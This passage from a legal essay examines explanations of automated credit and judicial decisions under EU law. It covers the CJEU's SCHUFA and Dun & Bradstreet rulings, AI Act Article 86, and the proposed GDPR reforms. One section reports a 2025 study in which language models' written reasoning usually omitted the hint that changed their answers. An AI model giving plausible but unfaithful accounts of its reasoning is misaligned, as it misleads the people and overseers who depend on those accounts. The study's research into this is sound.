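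This fits the formal argumentation programs that Esposito discussed in 2021 better than current language models, which easily produce vague and arguable prose. It also gives little weight to the people who interpreted the rule when they encoded it. Stating their choices precisely, such as whether "income" includes child benefit, makes a decision easier to contest, but forty pages of calculations probably would not.

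Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt the value of explaining machine decisions to the people affected. They identify four functions of reason-giving in law: it improves the decision, supports due process, respects the human agency of both sides and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Improving the decision depends on human psychology, because people who expect to give reasons work more slowly and carefully and worry about what colleagues will think. A model's prediction stays the same whether or not anyone explains it later. On due process, they argue that the usual technical methods provide clues for experts, and that some laypeople would struggle even with a bar chart. They also question whether a machine can acknowledge anyone's humanity.

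They find that explanations serve only the fourth function well, and this worries them. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An explanation could therefore make a refused applicant accept a bad decision, which would leave her worse off than if she had received no explanation and stayed suspicious.

Ződi's limit partly answers the point about better decisions. If a bank may use only models whose results it can explain in everyday terms, the duty to give reasons influences the people who choose and design the model before it makes any decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention a possible effect on designers but expect it to be weak. That seems too pessimistic where the duty can rule out a model. Their worry about persuasion is harder to dismiss, because Ződi's criteria, such as a believable story in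 ordinary language, also make false explanations convincing.

### Readable but unfaithful explanations

A back-translation can be readable but unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what actually produced the output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the written reasoning of two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length and detail were not evidence of faithfulness.

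The percentages are weak evidence of how often a current system would mislead a loan applicant, because both models are several generations old and the test used multiple-choice questions, not loan decisions. The study does establish that a model can write coherent reasons that omit the input that changed its answer. The risk is at least as great when a bank uses a language model to explain a score from a separate system. Unless the bank supplies reliable information about how that system produced the score, the language model's explanation can only be a guess.

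Slosser and Olsen argued in Internet Policy Review that the law needs reasons that justify a decision, not access to the motivations behind it. They could therefore accept some letters that don't give the actual cause of a refusal. If a short account history is enough to justify refusing a loan, it may not matter that the applicant's postcode actually lowered her score. But the bank would then have to show that it refuses everyone with such a short history, and it cannot show that from the score. If it lends to similar applicants with other postcodes, the stated reason is a pretext.

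If the letter gives a short account history as the reason for the refusal, an examiner with access to the system can lengthen the history in the file, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, a longer history alone would not have helped the applicant, and the letter is at best incomplete. She cannot run this test herself or detect the problem by reading the letter more carefully.

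Speed-camera notices largely avoid the problem because the software fills in a standard sentence with the same numbers that triggered the fine. A lender could do the same with a short list of rules or a simple points table. Ződi proposed his limit so that people could understand decisions, but simpler models would also make it much easier to check that the stated reasons actually produced the result.

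## What EU law requires of an explanation

When Ződi's article appeared in 2022, it was unclear whether EU law gave people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU has since largely confirmed that it does, in rulings on two disputes about credit scores. In both, one company turned a customer away because of a score that another company had calculated.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

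SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender chose whether to lend. On that view, only the lender would have had a duty to explain, and it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

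The Court closed this gap in December 2023 (Case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The ruling also settled whether Article 22 forbids automated decisions by default or only lets people object to them. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company needs one of the listed exceptions before it automates a decision. Mike also draws on national cases to argue that a human signature does not exempt a decision from Article 22 if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. This brings the law closer to Ződi's definition of explainability, which always included recommendations that a human formally adopts.

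### The €10 phone contract

The second case began in Austria, where a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least to justify adequately why it could not. The customer then went to another court to enforce that ruling. That court did not know what the agency had to do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

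The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 (Case C-203/22) that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company can fail this test by giving too much information as well as too little. Datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that under the judgment neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Both may be complete, but a customer can't readily find in them the fact that counted against her. The Court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have led to a different result.

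This standard follows from the purpose of the right. Mike reports that the Court treated access to information under Article 15(1)(h) as a means of exercising the Article 22(3) rights to express one's view and contest a decision. An explanation therefore has to give the customer something she can contest, such as a claim that she owes a debt that is not hers.

The judgment goes well beyond the general description of a system that, in 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read the GDPR as requiring. The customer can now ask about her own data and result. The duty also rests on a binding article rather than on recital 71. But the Court did not require the agency to show that the refusal was justified, so the customer has a right to learn how her score came about, though not necessarily a right to reasons as lawyers use the word.

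The words "actually applied" matter for the dispute over whether a decision-maker's stated reasons must be the real ones. Slosser and Olsen argued that a legal explanation needs good justifying reasons, whatever motivated the decision. If a bank explains a refusal with a sound reason that its model never used, the reason might justify the refusal, but the bank would still have breached its duty under Article 15. The two positions are compatible, since Slosser and Olsen were writing about legal justification and the Court was interpreting a right of access to information. But a company that automates decisions in the EU cannot rely on a plausible explanation it invented afterwards.

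Dun & Bradstreet also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that a company that does so must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally excluded access wherever it would endanger a trade secret. Datenschutz-notizen reports that this law has not been repealed, although Austrian courts and authorities must no longer apply it. Mike warns that selective disclosure can still make it hard to check a score for bias or error.

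The judgment leaves part of the refusal unexplained. Dun & Bradstreet could explain how it assessed the customer, but not why the phone operator required the credit standing it did for a €10 contract.

### One refusal in four versions

An invented example of a loan refusal shows how the Court's standard differs from Ződi's. A bank's software gives an applicant a score of 574 and automatically refuses her because the cut-off is 590. The example treats each factor's contribution to the score as exact, as it would be in a simple points table, although for a black-box model it would be an estimate.

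| Form of explanation | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Reason codes | "Insufficient account history. Existing debts." |
| Feature attribution | "The average applicant scores 610. Your account history of eight months lowered your score by 30 points and your debts of €6,000 lowered it by 18. Your income of €31,000 raised it by 12. Your score is 574." |
| Counterfactual | "We would have approved the loan if your account history had been 20 months long and everything else had stayed the same." |
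| Norm, facts and application | "The law allows us to lend only to people who are likely to repay. Our credit policy treats a score below 590 as showing that repayment is too uncertain. Your score is 574, so we have refused the loan." |

The reason codes would almost certainly fail the Court's test, because they name two kinds of data without explaining how the bank used them. Mike describes a Swedish decision that supports this conclusion. In March 2022, Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank, whose privacy notice listed the types of data used in its automated credit decisions. The authority said the notice should also state the circumstances that always lead to a refusal. That case concerned information that a company gives in advance, but a bare list of factors has the same weakness after a refusal.

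The attribution comes closest to explaining which data the bank used and how, but it omits the cut-off, so the applicant cannot tell how much 30 points matter. If she knew that she needed 590, she could work out that removing either deduction would have been enough for her to pass. Without the deduction for debts, for instance, she would have scored 592.

The counterfactual is easier to read, and the Court specifically mentioned this kind of information. But on its own it could hide a decisive mistake. If the €6,000 debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant should have got the loan, but a letter that mentions only her account history gives her no reason to check. The attribution, the cut-off and the counterfactual together would probably satisfy the Court if the bank put them in plain words.

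The last version looks most like a legal decision, but it would also fail the Court's test on its own, because it doesn't show how the bank turned the applicant's data into 574. It wouldn't satisfy Ződi either. It has the form he calls for in his English abstract, but in his fuller account he also requires the institutional context, the data and the steps of the decision, in a story that makes sense to ordinary people. To turn "Your score is 574" into such a story, the bank would have to add, for example, that customers with less than a year of account history had missed payments more often.

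A letter that met all of Ződi's demands would therefore usually satisfy the Court as well, if it was concise and accurate. But the Court could also accept a letter that left out the norm, which Ződi's standard requires.

### What a private lender can cite

An official who refuses a benefit can cite the statute that sets the conditions for it. A private lender usually can't, because people have no general right to a loan and the law mostly sets outer limits on lending. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. The directive also entitles consumers to ask for an explanation when the assessment involves automated processing of their data. Anti-discrimination law bars lenders from using some criteria.

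Within these limits, the lender's own policy determines the result, so the lender has to cite that policy. In the invented case, 574 is too low because the bank chose a cutoff of 590, which the statute does not set. The bank presumably considered how many defaults it could afford, and a more cautious bank might have chosen 620.

If the bank has no rule requiring a minimum length of account history, a letter that cites one does not describe the procedure the bank applied. A lender that wants to cite such rules as reasons has to use them to make its decisions. Otherwise, the rule it can honestly cite is the cut-off, which gives the applicant little to dispute except the data and the calculation.

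### How legal experts judged technical explanations

Some lawyers think the GDPR already requires more than the Court has said. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The explanation dialogues* that a company must tell people enough for them to understand the "reasons, normative basis, and logic" of a decision. They infer this from the right to contest a decision and the GDPR's principles of fairness and transparency. On this reading, EU law would be much closer to Ződi's standard.

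State and colleagues also tested whether the usual technical methods produce legally adequate explanations. They constructed a case in which a bank decides a credit application with a model that people cannot readily interpret, and showed several explanations of the model's output to a selected group of academics and practitioners in law and AI. Some explanations used SHAP, a feature attribution method based on game theory. Others were contrastive, presenting a similar applicant who received a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires, interviewed six legal professionals, and sorted the answers into themes.

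The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts were more likely to consider an explanation compliant if it helped a person exercise her rights, which is close to the purpose the Court gave the right of access.

The study had too few participants to show how common these opinions are among lawyers. It also excluded the AI Act, credit law and national rules, although France and Hungary, Ződi's own country, already had an explicit legal right to an explanation. Its most useful finding is that even people who work on AI and law struggled with a chart of feature contributions. A refused applicant will probably need a good deal of extra text to understand one.

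According to the study, the bank also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the explanation, usually from several true ones. In the invented case, it could mention the account history, which the applicant can't change quickly, and leave out the debts, which she might dispute.

Mike concludes that explainable AI is necessary but not sufficient under Article 22(3). People cannot contest a black-box output without some account of how it was produced, but Mike would also require genuine human oversight, a right to challenge the decision and an assessment of the system's risks to people's data and rights. Suppose the applicant has a short account history because she has just moved from another country, where she repaid several loans. A perfect explanation would tell her that her short history lowered her score by 30 points, but this would help her only if someone at the bank could consider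 the foreign records and overrule the score.

Mike also argues that several automated steps can together fall under Article 22, even if none would alone. For example, a delivery platform might repeatedly lower a courier's ranking until he can no longer earn a living from its work. Ződi's definition concerns single outputs, so it fits such cases poorly. An explanation of one day's ranking would leave out the decline that harmed the courier.

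### Judges who use AI

Judges had to give reasons long before any decisions were automated. In Europe this duty follows from the right to a fair trial, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both guarantee. The duty is less demanding than Ződi's account of judicial reasoning might suggest. A judge has to address only the arguments that could determine the outcome, and can sometimes simply adopt a lower court's reasoning. At the European level the duty is also formal, so a court can fulfil it with reasons that turn out to be wrong.

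A judge who relied heavily on a risk score could therefore write a judgment that meets the minimum without discussing the score. Article 22 would rarely help the defendant, because the judge formally makes the decision. Ződi warned of a similar danger in 2025.

Legal scholars have considered extending the duty to cover the use of AI. A judge would have to disclose whether she used a system, at what stage, and how much its output influenced the judgment. She might also have to explain how the system works. Disclosure seems more useful, since the parties learn that there is something to challenge and it takes the judge a few sentences. A personal duty to give a technical explanation is harder to justify, because the judge did not build the system and would probably have to repeat what its supplier told her.

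### The position in December 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation in Article 86. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Article 86 applies even when a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The "main elements of the decision" could include the norm, which would bring the law closer to Ződi's standard, but the Court has not yet interpreted the phrase. Article 86 applies only where EU law does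 not already provide the same right.

It is unclear whether people can already use the right in Article 86. The Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. It postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk obligations, so one could argue that it kept the original date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a company could reply that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply. Until then, a refused applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

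In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make it easier to call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract, so a bank could automate loan refusals on that ground even if a loan officer could have made the same decisions.

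The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the first Council draft, which it said appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's basic structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A May draft kept much of the rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, which would guide interpretation but not be binding (Barczentewicz, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). Barczentewicz, whose organisation had supported several of the Commission's reforms, regrets this last change.

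The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Other parts of the text had changed since May. For example, the time a website must wait before repeating a refused cookie request fell from six months to four. The October version of Article 22 may therefore differ from the May wording.

Proposed changes to the right of access may matter more to people who want an explanation, because the Court based its 2025 standard on Article 15. The Commission wanted to treat requests as abusive if they were made for purposes other than data protection. A lender might then have argued that an applicant who wanted to challenge a loan refusal was not protecting her data, although the GDPR gives her the right to contest automated decisions. In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) instead required the company to show that the requester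 had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal of access to claim compensation.

None of these changes to the GDPR is law. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament is expected to agree on its position in February 2027.
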